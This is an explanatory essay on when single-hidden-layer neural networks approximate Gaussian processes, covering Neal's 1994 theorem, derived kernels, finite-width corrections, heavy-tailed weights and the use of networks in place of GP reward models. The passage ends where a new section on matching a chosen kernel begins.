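# Single-layer neural networks as approximations of Gaussian processes, and when the equivalence holds

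## Gaussian processes, neural networks and reward models

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Statisticians and engineers use GPs to estimate an unknown function from a limited number of measurements, largely because every estimate comes with an error bar. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are tuned during training until the outputs fit the data. Neural networks can handle far larger datasets than GPs can, but they ordinarily give estimates without error bars. In 1994 Radford Neal found that a network with one layer of hidden units and random weights approaches a GP as the number of hidden units grows without limit.

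In *Learning rewards for robotic ultrasound scanning using probabilistic temporal ranking*, Burke, Lu and colleagues (2020) first scored a robot's ultrasound images with a GP, then offered a neural network as a replacement because such networks are "known to approximate Gaussian processes". Whether this justifies the replacement depends on what "approximate" means, and the word can cover at least three claims.

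### Distributions over functions

The depth of a lake along a line from shore to shore is an example of an unknown function f. Before anyone measures it, the depth at each point is a random quantity, and the depths at neighbouring points are related. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Regression*, a chapter of their textbook on the subject, define a Gaussian process (GP) as a collection of random variables, "any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution". If the lake's depth is modelled as a GP, the depths at any ten points on the line follow a multivariate bell curve, and the same holds for any other finite number of points.

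A mean function and a kernel together specify a Gaussian process. The mean function m(x) gives the expected value at x and is usually set to zero to simplify notation. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance of the values at x and x′, so k(x, x) is the variance at x. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−½|x − x′|²), which equals 1 when the two inputs coincide, 0.61 when they are one unit apart and 0.01 at three units. Values at nearby inputs are therefore strongly correlated, values at distant inputs are nearly independent, and a function drawn at random from this GP looks smooth. Dividing the distance by a small "length-scale" before applying the formula gives functions that wiggle more. The kernel contains nearly all of a GP's assumptions about the unknown function, so it matters which kernel a network corresponds to.

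The distribution before any data arrive is the prior. Conditioning it on data gives the posterior, and for a GP this step has an exact formula. Suppose someone measures f without noise at inputs x₁, …, xₙ and obtains the values y. Let K be the n-by-n matrix of kernel values between those inputs, and let c be the list of kernel values between them and a new test input t. With a zero prior mean, the posterior at t is Gaussian with

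mean = cᵀ K⁻¹ y

variance = k(t, t) − cᵀ K⁻¹ c

With a single observation, the posterior can be computed without matrices. If the prior variance is 1 at both inputs and the covariance between them is 0.5, the posterior mean at t is 0.5 × 1 × y = 0.5y, and the posterior variance is 1 − 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.75. An observation of y = 2 therefore moves the mean at t from 0 to 1 but reduces the standard deviation only from 1 to about 0.87. Garnett's *Gaussian Processes*, a chapter of a textbook on optimization, gives the general rule that a single observation shrinks the standard deviation by a factor of √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two values. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce the standard deviation to 0.44.

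The variance at t does not depend on y, so measurements of 2 and 200 give the same error bar. For a fixed kernel, the variance depends only on where the measurements lie. The mean is a weighted sum of kernel functions, one centred on each observed input. The only change needed to account for noise is to add the noise variance to the diagonal of K. In the example, noise of variance 1 reduces the posterior mean to 0.25y and raises the variance to 0.875.

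Exact GP prediction requires solving a linear system with the matrix K, which takes work that grows as the cube of the number of observations. Rasmussen and Williams describe a test on a robot arm, predicting the torque at one joint from 21 measurements of position, velocity and acceleration. The GP's mean squared error was 0.011 of the variance in the torques, against 0.075 for linear regression. But the exact computation was impractical with 44,484 training cases, so the GP result comes from an approximation built on a subset of 4,096. For large datasets, it would be useful to have a model that behaves like a GP but needs less computation.

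### Networks with one hidden layer

The candidate is a network that computes

f(x) = b + Σⱼ vⱼ φ(aⱼ + wⱼ·x)

where the sum runs over H hidden units. Unit j multiplies the inputs by its weights wⱼ, adds a constant aⱼ (a "bias") and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function φ, for instance the S-shaped tanh. The output multiplies each unit's result by a further weight vⱼ, adds everything up and adds a last constant b. The number H is the width of the network.

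Even small networks of this kind can fit functions of quite different shapes. Bishop (2006), in the textbook chapter *Neural Networks*, trains a network with three tanh units on 50 points from each of four curves: a parabola, a sine, an absolute value and a step. The fitted functions follow all four. With enough hidden units, a network of this form can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. This universal approximation theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist for any one such function, which could be the posterior mean of a GP, but not that training will find them. Neal's theorem instead describes the distribution of functions that random weights produce.

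A network has such a spread when its weights are drawn at random, because each draw of the weights determines a function. A distribution over weights is therefore also a distribution over functions, and one can ask whether it is a GP. The question has to be about functions because different weights can compute the same function. By Bishop's count, a network with three tanh units has 48 equivalent settings of the weights, since reordering the units or flipping their signs leaves the function unchanged.

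The term "single-layer network" is ambiguous. Bishop noted in 2006 that authors count layers differently, and that the network above is called "3-layer", "single-hidden-layer" or, in the usage he recommended, "two-layer". In the GP literature, "single-layer" usually means one hidden layer. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) uses "single-layer" in a section heading and "single-hidden layer" in the sentence below it, and *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (2025) also studies networks with one hidden layer. Elsewhere, the term means a network with no hidden layer. Bishop (2024), in *Deep Learning*, titles a chapter on linear regression "Single-layer Networks: Regression", and the online textbook section *Linear Regression* presents that model as one fully connected layer with a single output unit.

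Neal's theorem applies to networks with one hidden layer. Without a hidden layer, the network reduces to f(x) = b + w·x, which has no width to take to infinity. With Gaussian weights, this model is already exactly a GP at any size, as Rasmussen and Williams show for linear models in general. However, every function it can produce is a flat plane, so a reward built on it cannot peak at a good position and fall away on both sides. The phrase "single layer fully connected network" in Burke and colleagues' paper could describe either model, so the reader needs to know which one they built.

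### Rewards from comparisons

A reward model is a learned function r that gives a score to a state of the world, such as a camera image, or to an answer from a language model. People train one when they can recognise a good result but cannot write down a formula for it. Asking them for scores directly tends to give unreliable numbers, so the usual data are comparisons: of these two, which is better? The comparison likelihood connects such judgements to scores. If items 1 and 2 have rewards r₁ and r₂, then

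P(item 1 preferred to item 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives 0.73, and a two-point lead gives 0.88. The formula is called the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper. According to *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), it has become the default objective for reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes language models to people's preferences.

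Fitting a neural reward model means adjusting its weights to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. Training lowers the average of the loss −log σ(r_winner − r_loser) over all comparisons. A pair that the model ranks correctly by two points has a loss of 0.13, and a pair it ranks wrongly by two points has a loss of 2.13, so the wrongly ranked pairs have more influence on the weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Because the predictions depend only on these differences, adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change them. A score of 7 therefore has no meaning by itself. The sensible checks are how well the model predicts comparisons that were absent from training, whether its probabilities are accurate, and how a system behaves when it pursues the reward.

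This maximum likelihood procedure produces a point estimate, a single reward function with no distribution around it. A GP reward model instead combines a GP prior over r with the same comparison likelihood to get a posterior over reward functions. A judgement of "better" or "worse" is not a Gaussian measurement, so the exact formula above no longer applies and practitioners approximate the posterior. For any state, the posterior gives an expected reward and a standard deviation.

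The neural model also outputs probabilities, but these account for inconsistency in judges' choices, not for the model's uncertainty about its scores. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry formula by letting the difference between two scores vary at random according to a logistic distribution. In the standard formula, that distribution has the same width for every pair, regardless of how much data the model has seen on either item. A prediction of 0.5 from a point estimate may therefore mean that two images are equally good, or that the training data contained nothing like them.

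Uncertainty about the reward also changes the prediction. Suppose we estimate that item 1 leads by two points. Using that estimate alone gives a probability of 0.88 that a judge prefers item 1. If the posterior for the lead is Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, averaging the sigmoid over that posterior gives about 0.78. Rasmussen and Williams draw the same contrast for regression in general. A Bayesian prediction averages over all parameter values, weighted by posterior probability, whereas other schemes typically pick one value by some criterion. In their robot-arm test, two of the rival methods did not produce full predictive distributions, so they had no score for how probable they had made the true torques.

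This loss matters little for a system that only ranks images, since the expected reward is enough for that. But a system that has to avoid or explore regions where the reward is uncertain also needs the spread. Burke and colleagues acknowledge that their network comes "at the expense of uncertainty quantification", and that the uncertainty could have been used in policies designed to avoid risk.

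### Three meanings of "approximates"

The statement that a network approximates a GP can make any of these claims:

- (a) Untrained networks, with weights drawn at random, have the same distribution as functions drawn from the GP.
- (b) A trained network predicts what the GP would predict from the same data.
- (c) The network supplies the GP's uncertainty about those predictions.

Each claim can be tested on the example with one observation. If (a) holds, the pairs of outputs that thousands of random, untrained networks give at the two inputs should follow a two-dimensional Gaussian with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.5. If (b) holds, a network trained on the single value y should output 0.5y at t. If (c) holds, the method should also report a variance of 0.75 at t, but one trained network has only one output there, so there is nothing to compute a variance from.

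A network can pass the first test but fail the second. Any function that passes through the observation fits it perfectly, whatever its value at t, so maximum likelihood gives no reason to choose 0.5y over any other value there. The trained network's output at t depends on its initial weights, the training rule and when training stopped, none of which is involved in conditioning a GP.

In *Computing with infinite networks*, Williams (1996) wrote that an infinite number of hidden units makes sense to a Bayesian, who treats the random weights as a prior and then conditions on the data. Someone who instead trains the network by maximizing the likelihood of a finite dataset will overfit. The step from prior to posterior still needed its own proof, which Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) supplied in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*. They remarked that the earlier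 evidence was empirical and limited to small datasets or architectures. Their result is about the exact posterior over functions, whereas running gradient descent once and keeping the final weights gives a single function.

*A connection between probability, physics and neural networks* (2022) calls a network "equivalent to a specific GP" when the covariance of its outputs, computed as an average over random weights, equals the GP's kernel. This is equivalence in sense (a), but the loose wording makes it easy to mistake for (b).

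Replacing a GP reward model with a trained network requires (b), at least up to a constant added to every reward. If the system uses the error bars, the replacement also requires (c). The 1994 theorem states (a). A network that doesn't resemble the GP may still score images as well or better, but then experiments on the trained network have to justify the replacement.

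## Neal's 1994 theorem: a random network with one hidden layer becomes a Gaussian process

A Bayesian who fits a neural network has to choose a probability distribution for the weights before seeing any data. But people have beliefs about the function the network computes, such as how smooth it is, how large its values get and how quickly it varies, rather than about individual weights. In the technical report *Priors for Infinite Networks*, Neal (1994) therefore worked out what distribution over functions a given distribution over weights produces. The report became a chapter of his doctoral thesis and later of a book (Neal, 1996).

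The number of hidden units made the choice harder. Around 1990, people commonly kept networks small to prevent overfitting. In *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, a lecture that restates the early results, Neal (2022) objects that the real function is seldom a sum of three tanh curves, and that having little data is no reason to assume a simple function. Neal wanted priors that would stay sensible however many hidden units the network had, which requires the distribution over functions to converge to a limit as the width H grows.

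Neal's thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, reports good results on small datasets from large networks with such priors. Neal averaged his predictions over many settings of the weights, sampled from the posterior, so his argument for large networks doesn't apply to maximum likelihood training.

### From hidden units to a Gaussian process

The network is the one defined earlier, f(x) = b + Σⱼ vⱼ φ(aⱼ + wⱼ·x), with H hidden units. Write hⱼ(x) for the value of unit j at input x. A convenient version of the theorem assumes the following:

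- Each unit draws its input weights wⱼ and bias aⱼ independently of the other units, from one distribution that does not change with H.
- The output weights are vⱼ = (ω/√H)sⱼ, where the sⱼ are independent draws from a fixed distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They are also independent of the input weights and biases.
- The average of hⱼ(x)² over random weights is finite at every input x (the activation is "square-integrable").
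- The output bias b is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ_b².
- The scales ω and σ_b, and those of the input weights and biases, are fixed numbers.

At a single input x, unit j contributes vⱼhⱼ(x) to the output. This contribution has mean zero, because vⱼ has mean zero and is independent of hⱼ(x). Its variance is (ω²/H) E[φ(x)²], where φ(x) is the value of a randomly drawn hidden unit at x and E denotes the average over random weights. The H contributions are independent, so their variances add up to ω² E[φ(x)²], and H cancels. Because the contributions are also identically distributed with finite variance, their sum approaches a Gaussian as H grows, by the central limit theorem. Adding the Gaussian bias b keeps the limit Gaussian.

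For the network to be a GP, its outputs at different inputs must also be jointly Gaussian. At inputs x₁, …, xₙ, unit j contributes a list of n numbers, vⱼhⱼ(x₁), …, vⱼhⱼ(xₙ). The numbers within a list depend on one another because they share the same weights, but lists from different units are independent. The multivariate central limit theorem applies to sums of such lists.

The multivariate version follows from the one-dimensional one. Grouped by hidden unit, any weighted sum of the outputs, c₁f(x₁) + … + cₙf(xₙ), equals Σⱼ vⱼ[c₁hⱼ(x₁) + … + cₙhⱼ(xₙ)], apart from the bias. This is again a sum of independent, identically distributed terms, so it approaches a Gaussian. If every weighted sum of a list of random numbers is Gaussian, the list is jointly Gaussian. Der and Lee, in *Beyond Gaussian Processes*, use this step in their proof.

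To find the kernel, multiply f(x) by f(x′) and average. Products involving two different units average to zero, because their output weights are independent with mean zero. The H products of a unit with itself contribute (ω²/H) E[φ(x)φ(x′)] each, and the bias adds its variance:

k(x, x′) = σ_b² + ω² E[φ(x)φ(x′)]

Step-shaped units, which output −1 on one side of a threshold and +1 on the other, make this formula easy to evaluate. Suppose there is one input variable, no output bias and ω = 1. The product φ(x)φ(x′) is −1 if the unit's threshold lies between x and x′, which happens with some probability p, and +1 otherwise. The covariance is therefore 1 − 2p, so a probability of 0.1 gives a correlation of 0.8. For nearby inputs, p is proportional to the distance between them, so the correlation drops linearly with distance and the resulting functions are jagged, like Brownian motion paths. With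 smooth units such as tanh, the correlation between nearby inputs drops with the square of the distance, and the functions are smooth. Williams derived the first exact kernels for other activations in 1996, and later researchers added more.

The covariance calculation holds for any H. Antognini (2019), in *Finite size corrections for neural network Gaussian processes*, points out that a finite network has the same covariance as the infinite one, and that infinite width is needed only to make the distribution Gaussian. A network with a single hidden unit therefore has the GP's mean and kernel, although its random functions look nothing like draws from the GP. This one-unit network would meet the criterion used in the 2022 paper that calls a network "equivalent" to a GP when their covariances match.

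### What goes wrong without each assumption

Dividing the standard deviation of the output weights by √H keeps the variance of the output constant as the number of hidden units H grows. If the output weights had variance 1 at every width, the standard deviation of the sum over hidden units would grow as √H, so it would be 100 times as large with 10,000 units as with one. If their variance were ω²/H², the sum would shrink to zero as H grows, leaving only the bias b.

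The distribution of the hidden units must also stay fixed. Antognini's experiments use Glorot uniform, a common default initialization that shrinks the input weights as the hidden layer widens. For his networks with one input and one output, the output variance was only 1/64 at 128 units, and it would go to zero at infinite width. He could still compare the shape of the distribution with a Gaussian's by giving the Gaussian the same variance. But without rescaling, the outputs do not approach a GP with a fixed, non-zero kernel.

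Identical distributions matter because they prevent a few units from dominating the sum. Der and Lee give a counterexample with step-shaped hidden units and independent output weights of finite variance, where weight j equals +2⁻ʲ or −2⁻ʲ with equal probability. At any input, the output of the infinite network is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The first unit supplies three quarters of the variance, and all the units after the tenth together change the output by less than 0.001. Weights with different distributions still give a Gaussian limit if they meet the Lindeberg condition, which formally requires that no single term dominates. For example, Der and Lee prove that independent output weights with a common bound give a Gaussian limit if their total variance grows to infinity before rescaling.

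Independent and identically distributed output weights with variance ω²/H do not guarantee a Gaussian process limit. In *Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, Lee, Ayed and colleagues (2022) analyse a network in which each hidden unit is active with probability 2/H. The output weight of an active unit is a standard Gaussian, and that of an inactive unit is zero. The variance is therefore 2/H, the same as for Gaussian weights with ω² = 2. But as H grows, the number of active units approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 2, so in about 14% of draws no unit is active and the function is zero everywhere. The list above excludes this case because it requires the weights to be rescaled copies of one fixed distribution, whereas here the shape of the distribution changes with H.

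Independence across units makes a wide network an average over many different units. If all H units shared the same input weights and bias, the network would reduce to φ(a + w·x) multiplied by one random number, plus b, so every function it could produce would have the shape of a single hidden unit. *Neural Network Field Theories* (Demirtas, Halverson and colleagues, 2023) shows that even a slight violation of independence can keep the distribution non-Gaussian at infinite width. Orthogonal initialization, a practical scheme that Antognini mentions, violates independence because it constrains the weights jointly. The simple proof doesn't cover that scheme, although a Gaussian limit may still hold.

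The square of a bounded activation such as tanh always has a finite average. The ReLU activation, max(0, z), is unbounded, but its square also has a finite average when the input weights and biases are Gaussian. If the input weights instead follow a Cauchy distribution, which has infinite variance, the average square of a ReLU unit's value is infinite and the central limit theorem does not apply. The theorem still applies to tanh units with the same input weights.

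Williams stated Neal's result as holding "for fixed hyperparameters". This condition is easy to overlook because Bayesian modellers often give the scales of the weights a distribution. If the scales are random, the network approaches a mixture of GPs. Sampling from the mixture means drawing a kernel, then drawing a function from the GP with that kernel. Suppose ω is 1 or 3 with equal probability and there is no output bias. The mixture then has the same covariance as a GP with ω² = 5, but it has heavier tails, and adding hidden units does not make the distribution Gaussian.

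The mixture's error bars depend on the observed value, unlike those of a GP with a fixed kernel. In the earlier example, a single noiseless observation y has a correlation of 0.5 with the value at a test input t. If the prior variance at both inputs is instead ω², an observation of 0.5 favours ω = 1 and gives a posterior standard deviation at t of about 1.5. An observation of 6 makes ω = 3 almost certain and raises the standard deviation to 2.6. Tsuchida, Roosta and Gallagher (2019), in *Richer priors for infinite wide multi-layer perceptrons*, reach a similar mixture from weights that are exchangeable within a layer (their order doesn't matter) but not independent. Predictions then require averaging over the kernel's hyperparameters. *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2025) describes a related proof that the posterior approaches a Student-t process, a heavier-tailed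 relative of the GP, if the variance of the last layer's weights and that of the noise follow an inverse-gamma distribution.

Neal recommends random hyperparameters in practice. In his 2022 lecture, increasing the scale of the input weights from 1 to 5 produces visibly wigglier functions. Because a modeller seldom knows the right scale, Neal gives it a prior that spans a few orders of magnitude. His practical models therefore correspond to mixtures of GPs. Neural network software ordinarily initializes weights with fixed scales, so this complication does not arise there.

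Most of the weights do not need to be Gaussian. The output weights can be uniform, or even random signs multiplied by ω/√H. The input weights and hidden biases can follow any distribution that keeps the average square of the hidden units finite, although a different distribution generally gives a different kernel. The output bias b is the exception because there is only one, so it is not averaged with others, and a uniform b would leave the output non-Gaussian at any width. Setting b to zero avoids the problem.

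These assumptions are more explicit than those in Neal's original argument. Tsuchida and colleagues note that he did not formally work out for which weight distributions and activations the central limit theorem holds. Der and Lee proved the result for bounded hidden units, and work since 2018 has weakened the conditions further.

### How close a finite network comes

Every real network has a finite width, so its outputs are generally only approximately Gaussian. One measure of the difference is excess kurtosis. For a variable with mean zero, this is the average fourth power divided by the square of the variance, minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian and positive for most distributions with heavier tails.

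Take ReLU units whose inputs, after weights and biases, are standard normal at the chosen x. Let the output weights be Gaussian with variance ω²/H and leave out the output bias. A ReLU sets half of its inputs to zero, so the average of h² is half the value for a standard normal, ½ × 1 = ½, and the average of h⁴ is ½ × 3 = 3/2. For a Gaussian output weight v, the average of v⁴ is 3ω⁴/H². The kurtosis of one unit's contribution is therefore

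(3ω⁴/H² × 3/2) / (ω²/H × ½)² = (9/2) / (1/4) = 18

and the excess is 15. When independent, identically distributed terms are added, the excess kurtosis of the sum is that of one term divided by the number of terms. The output's excess kurtosis is thus 15/H.

| Hidden units H | Excess kurtosis of the output |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 |

The excess comes from variation in the hidden layer. Given the hidden units' values at x, the output is a sum of Gaussian weights with known multipliers, so it is exactly Gaussian, with variance (ω²/H) Σⱼ hⱼ². This variance differs from one random network to the next. Its standard deviation is 71% of its mean at 10 units, 22% at 100 and 7% at 1,000. The output of a random narrow network therefore follows a mixture of Gaussians with noticeably different variances. At 10 units, one network in 1,024 outputs exactly zero at x, because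 all its ReLUs are off.

Small differences in kurtosis matter mainly in the tails. A Gaussian variable falls more than three standard deviations from its mean 0.27% of the time. This network's output does so about 0.36% of the time with 100 hidden units and about 0.28% with 1,000.

The constant 15 depends on the distribution of the output weights. With random signs as output weights, the same calculation gives 3/H, so a network with Gaussian output weights needs five times as many units to reach the same kurtosis.

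Antognini checked the size of the gap by simulating 100 million random networks with 128 ReLU units and uniform weights, and recording each one's output at the input x = 1. The distribution of outputs differed from a Gaussian in the way he had predicted from the fourth-order correction. In further runs with between 8 and 148 units, using 10 million networks at each width, the correction shrank as H^−1.07, close to the predicted H^−1. For his uniform weights, the calculation above gives an excess kurtosis of 3.48/H, or 0.027 at 128 units. He said practitioners typically use widths of 128 to 1,024.

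Higher-order departures from a Gaussian disappear faster as the network widens. Demirtas and colleagues measure them with cumulants, which are zero beyond second order for a Gaussian. For independent weights of this kind, the fourth cumulant shrinks as 1/H and the sixth as 1/H². Howard, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points*, observe that widening a network adds parameters but simplifies its distribution over functions, because the kernel determines that distribution in the infinite-width limit.

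These figures describe the output at one input. Even if a network's output is almost Gaussian at each of a thousand inputs, the joint distribution of those outputs can be further from Gaussian. Kurtosis also doesn't bound the overall distance between the network's output distribution and a Gaussian. Researchers have since proved such bounds, which, like the kurtosis calculation, apply to untrained networks.

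### Heavy-tailed weights

The limit is different when the output weights have infinite variance. Neal's 1994 report covered weights drawn from symmetric stable distributions, which have an index 0 < α ≤ 2. If H independent variables follow the same stable distribution with index α, their sum divided by H^(1/α) also follows that distribution. The Gaussian has α = 2, so the divisor is √H, and it is the only stable distribution with finite variance. The Cauchy distribution has α = 1, so the divisor is H, and the average of a thousand independent Cauchy draws is as spread out as a single draw.

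For a network of tanh units with Cauchy output weights, the width of the weight distribution therefore has to shrink as 1/H instead of 1/√H. The network then approaches a stable process, in which the outputs at any finite set of inputs follow a multivariate stable distribution. By Der and Lee's account, Neal had shown this for the output at one input but had only empirical evidence for several inputs at once. They completed the proof and found the joint distribution. Its characteristic function, a transform that determines a distribution completely, is

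exp(−σ^α E|t₁h(x₁) + … + tₙh(xₙ)|^α)

where σ sets the spread of the output weights and h is a randomly drawn hidden unit. At α = 2 the exponent is a quadratic expression in the t's, and the distribution is the multivariate Gaussian. Below 2, the variances are infinite and no covariance matrix can describe how the outputs depend on one another.

The functions also look different. They resemble Brownian motion when the units are step-shaped and the output weights are Gaussian, but have sudden large jumps when the output weights are Cauchy. Der and Lee trace these jumps to single hidden units with very large weights. Functions with jumps can be useful when the unknown quantity has abrupt edges, and *Wide stable neural networks* (2024) cites work that uses these networks as priors for recovering such signals from indirect measurements.

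*Stable behaviour of infinitely wide deep neural networks* (2020) extends the result to networks with several hidden layers. *α-Stable convergence of heavy-tailed infinitely-wide neural networks* (2021) covers a broader class of heavy-tailed weights but notes that such initializations are uncommon. Finite variance is therefore a safe assumption for most networks in use before training, but it is less safe afterwards, because the 2020 paper also finds support for heavy-tailed weights in trained image networks.

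### Hidden features

Neal saw a drawback in the Gaussian limit. In a passage that Lee and colleagues quote, he wrote that with Gaussian priors the contributions of individual hidden units are all negligible, so they do not represent "'hidden features' that capture important aspects of the data". He repeated the point in a 2022 lecture, describing the hidden units as "individually of no importance".

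The sizes of the weights show why. If the output weights are Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√H, the largest of 1,000 weights is typically about 0.1, and the largest of a million is about 0.005. Removing any one unit from a very wide network therefore hardly changes the function. If the weights are instead Cauchy with width 1/H, an average of about 0.64 weights exceed 1 in absolute value at any large H, and the chance of at least one is 47%. A few units then have a visible effect on the function even in an infinitely wide network, and under the posterior these units can represent features found in the data.

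The same drawback affects networks with several outputs. Two outputs that share all their hidden units become independent GPs in the limit, provided their biases are independent, so data about one don't help predict the other. This is a poor model for related tasks, which are likely to benefit from the same features. Heavy tails alone do not fix this, because outputs with independent weights remain independent in the stable limit. Neal's remedy is to make the weights leaving the same hidden unit depend on each other. Lee and colleagues do this by giving each unit a random variance that all its outgoing weights share. When some of these variances stay large in the limit, the outputs remain dependent and a few units remain important. A reward model usually has a single output, so the independence of outputs does not affect it, but the loss of hidden features still does.

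Neal also noted in his lecture that anyone who can compute the covariance function of the Gaussian limit can make predictions using matrix operations, with "no actual network needed". His theorem gave a reason to replace an infinitely wide Bayesian network with a GP, whereas Burke and colleagues replaced a GP with a network. For the stable limits, Neal knew of no feasible way to compute predictions directly from the limiting process, so he concluded that "actual networks might be useful after all" in that case.

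## Which Gaussian process the network approaches: kernels from 1996 onward

Neal proved that a Gaussian limit exists, but as Williams pointed out in 1996, the proof did not supply the kernel, which is needed to make predictions with a GP. Finding the kernel from the general formula requires working out the average E[φ(x)φ(x′)], which depends on the activation and on the distribution of the input weights and biases. Choosing an activation and a weight distribution therefore determines the GP, which is usually not the one a modeller would have chosen for the problem.

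Simulation can estimate the kernel to any desired accuracy by drawing many random hidden units, multiplying each unit's values at x and x′, and averaging the products. An exact formula also shows how the GP behaves everywhere, including far from any data.

### Sigmoidal and Gaussian units

Williams worked out the average for two activations. The first is the error function, erf, an S-shaped curve that looks very much like tanh after rescaling. Suppose the hidden biases are Gaussian with variance σ_a² and the input weights are Gaussian with variance σ_w². The totals that a unit receives at x and x′ then have covariance s(x, x′) = σ_a² + σ_w² x·x′, and

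E[φ(x)φ(x′)] = (2/π) arcsin( 2s(x, x′) / √[(1 + 2s(x, x))(1 + 2s(x′, x′))] )

A kernel is stationary if it depends only on the difference x − x′, as the squared exponential kernel does. The erf kernel is not stationary, because the network's weights have distributions centred on zero, so the kernel depends on where the inputs lie relative to the origin. Far from the origin, it approaches 1 − 2θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two inputs at the origin. The function therefore has nearly the same value at two distant inputs in the same direction, even if they are far apart, and nearly opposite values at two in opposite directions, where most of the sigmoids are close to +1 at one input and −1 at the other.

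Williams's second activation is a bump, exp(−|x − u|²/2σ_g²), with a random centre u that has variance σ_u² along each axis. The kernel is proportional to

exp(−|x|²/2σ_m²) × exp(−|x − x′|²/2σ_s²) × exp(−|x′|²/2σ_m²)

where σ_s² = 2σ_g² + σ_g⁴/σ_u² and σ_m² = 2σ_u² + σ_g². The middle factor is a squared exponential kernel. The outer factors pull the function towards zero away from the origin, where few bumps have their centres. Spreading the centres more widely weakens this pull, but it also thins out the bumps, so the output weights have to grow to keep the variance constant. Williams noted that a perfectly stationary kernel would need infinite ω², at which point the central limit theorem no longer applies.

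Once the kernel is known, computing an infinite network's predictions takes one matrix calculation. The only alternative in 1996 was to sample the weights of a large finite network from their posterior, which was slow, and it was hard to tell when the sampler had run long enough. Williams concluded that, "somewhat paradoxically", infinite networks may be easier to compute with than finite ones.

He also compared finite networks with the GP on data drawn from the erf GP, using a single input. The networks usually needed hundreds of hidden units to predict as well as the GP, although ten were sometimes enough. Their predictions were averaged over sampled weights, so we can't infer from this experiment how wide a network trained by gradient descent would have to be.

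### ReLU units

Most modern networks use ReLU units or close relatives of them. Cho and Saul (2009), in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, derived the corresponding kernel as one of a family that they named arc-cosine kernels:

k(x, x′) = (1/π) |x| |x′| [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]

This is the covariance of a ReLU network's outputs when the input weights are standard normal, there are no biases and ω² = 2. The prior variance at x is |x|².

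The kernel has no length-scale. Cho and Saul considered this convenient because users of the squared exponential kernel have to tune its width. It also means that users cannot make the functions wigglier by making this network's input weights larger, which only multiplies every function by a constant.

None of this makes the ReLU kernel a bad one. Cho and Saul tested arc-cosine kernels, including versions that imitate multilayer networks, on classifying rectangles in small images as tall or wide. Their error rates ranged from 22.36% to 25.64%, against 24.04% for the squared exponential kernel. Which kernel predicts better depends on the function being learned, and a network's activation determines its kernel even if the user never examines it.

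### A comparison with the Matérn kernel

GP users often choose a kernel from the Matérn family, as Burke and colleagues did for their ultrasound images. A parameter ν sets the smoothness of the functions. At ν = ½ they are jagged, and as ν grows without limit the kernel becomes the squared exponential. For ν = 3/2, two inputs at distance r have correlation

(1 + √3 r/ℓ) exp(−√3 r/ℓ)

where ℓ is the length-scale. The table compares this kernel, at ℓ = 1, with those of ReLU and erf networks for inputs of length 1. Both networks have standard normal input weights and no biases.

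| Angle between inputs | Distance | ReLU | erf | Matérn-3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 1.00 | 0.609 | 0.466 | 0.483 |
| 90° | 1.41 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.298 |
| 180° | 2.00 | 0 | −1 | 0.140 |

At 90 degrees the ReLU and Matérn correlations nearly agree, but no length-scale makes them agree at every angle. Raising ℓ to 1.28 increases the Matérn correlation at 60 degrees to the ReLU value of 0.609, but also increases the Matérn correlation at 90 degrees to 0.431, which is too high. At 180 degrees the ReLU correlation is zero because no unit is active at both x and −x, while a Matérn correlation is always positive. Since erf is an odd function, every erf network of this kind has f(−x) = −f(x), so learning that one input is good also means learning that its opposite is equally bad.

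The length of the input matters more than the angle. A ReLU network without biases has f(2x) = 2f(x), so doubling an input quadruples the prior variance, while the Matérn variance stays at 1. Suppose we observe a noise-free value y at an input x of length 1. The ReLU GP then predicts 2y at 2x and 10y at 10x, both with no uncertainty. The Matérn GP predicts 0.483y at 2x with a standard deviation of 0.88, and at 10x its prediction has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the same as the prior.

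Hidden biases soften this behaviour. Take a single input variable, give the ReLU and erf networks standard normal input weights and biases, and set σ_g = σ_u = 1 for the Gaussian bumps. After one noiseless observation y at x = 1, the four GPs make these predictions at x = 10:

| Kernel | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (ω² = 2) | 5.7y | 5.9 |
| erf (ω² = 1) | 0.82y | 0.73 |
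| Gaussian bumps (ω² = 1) | 0 | less than 0.0000001 |
| Matérn-3/2 (ℓ = 1) | 0 | 1.0 |

The ReLU GP continues the trend with widening error bars. The erf GP levels off, and its correlation with the observation never drops below 0.57 at any distance in that direction. The GP of Gaussian bumps predicts zero with almost no uncertainty, because hardly any bumps reach x = 10. Only the Matérn GP returns to its prior with the uncertainty intact. *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity* (Meronen, Trapp and Solin, 2021) plots the same patterns for GPs fitted to a small dataset: ReLU extrapolates, sigmoids saturate, and locally stationary kernels lose their uncertainty far from the data.

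The ReLU GP would extrapolate better if the relationship were a straight line. But if the reward peaks at a good position, the ReLU prior can put the highest predicted rewards in places nobody has measured, and a system that pursues the reward can be led there. The Matérn prior makes the reward in such places uncertain without predicting that it is high. These are predictions of exact GPs, and training a network introduces further differences.

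### Building a network to match a chosen kernel

In many cases, one can choose the activation and the weight distribution to produce the desired GP, even with one hidden layer.

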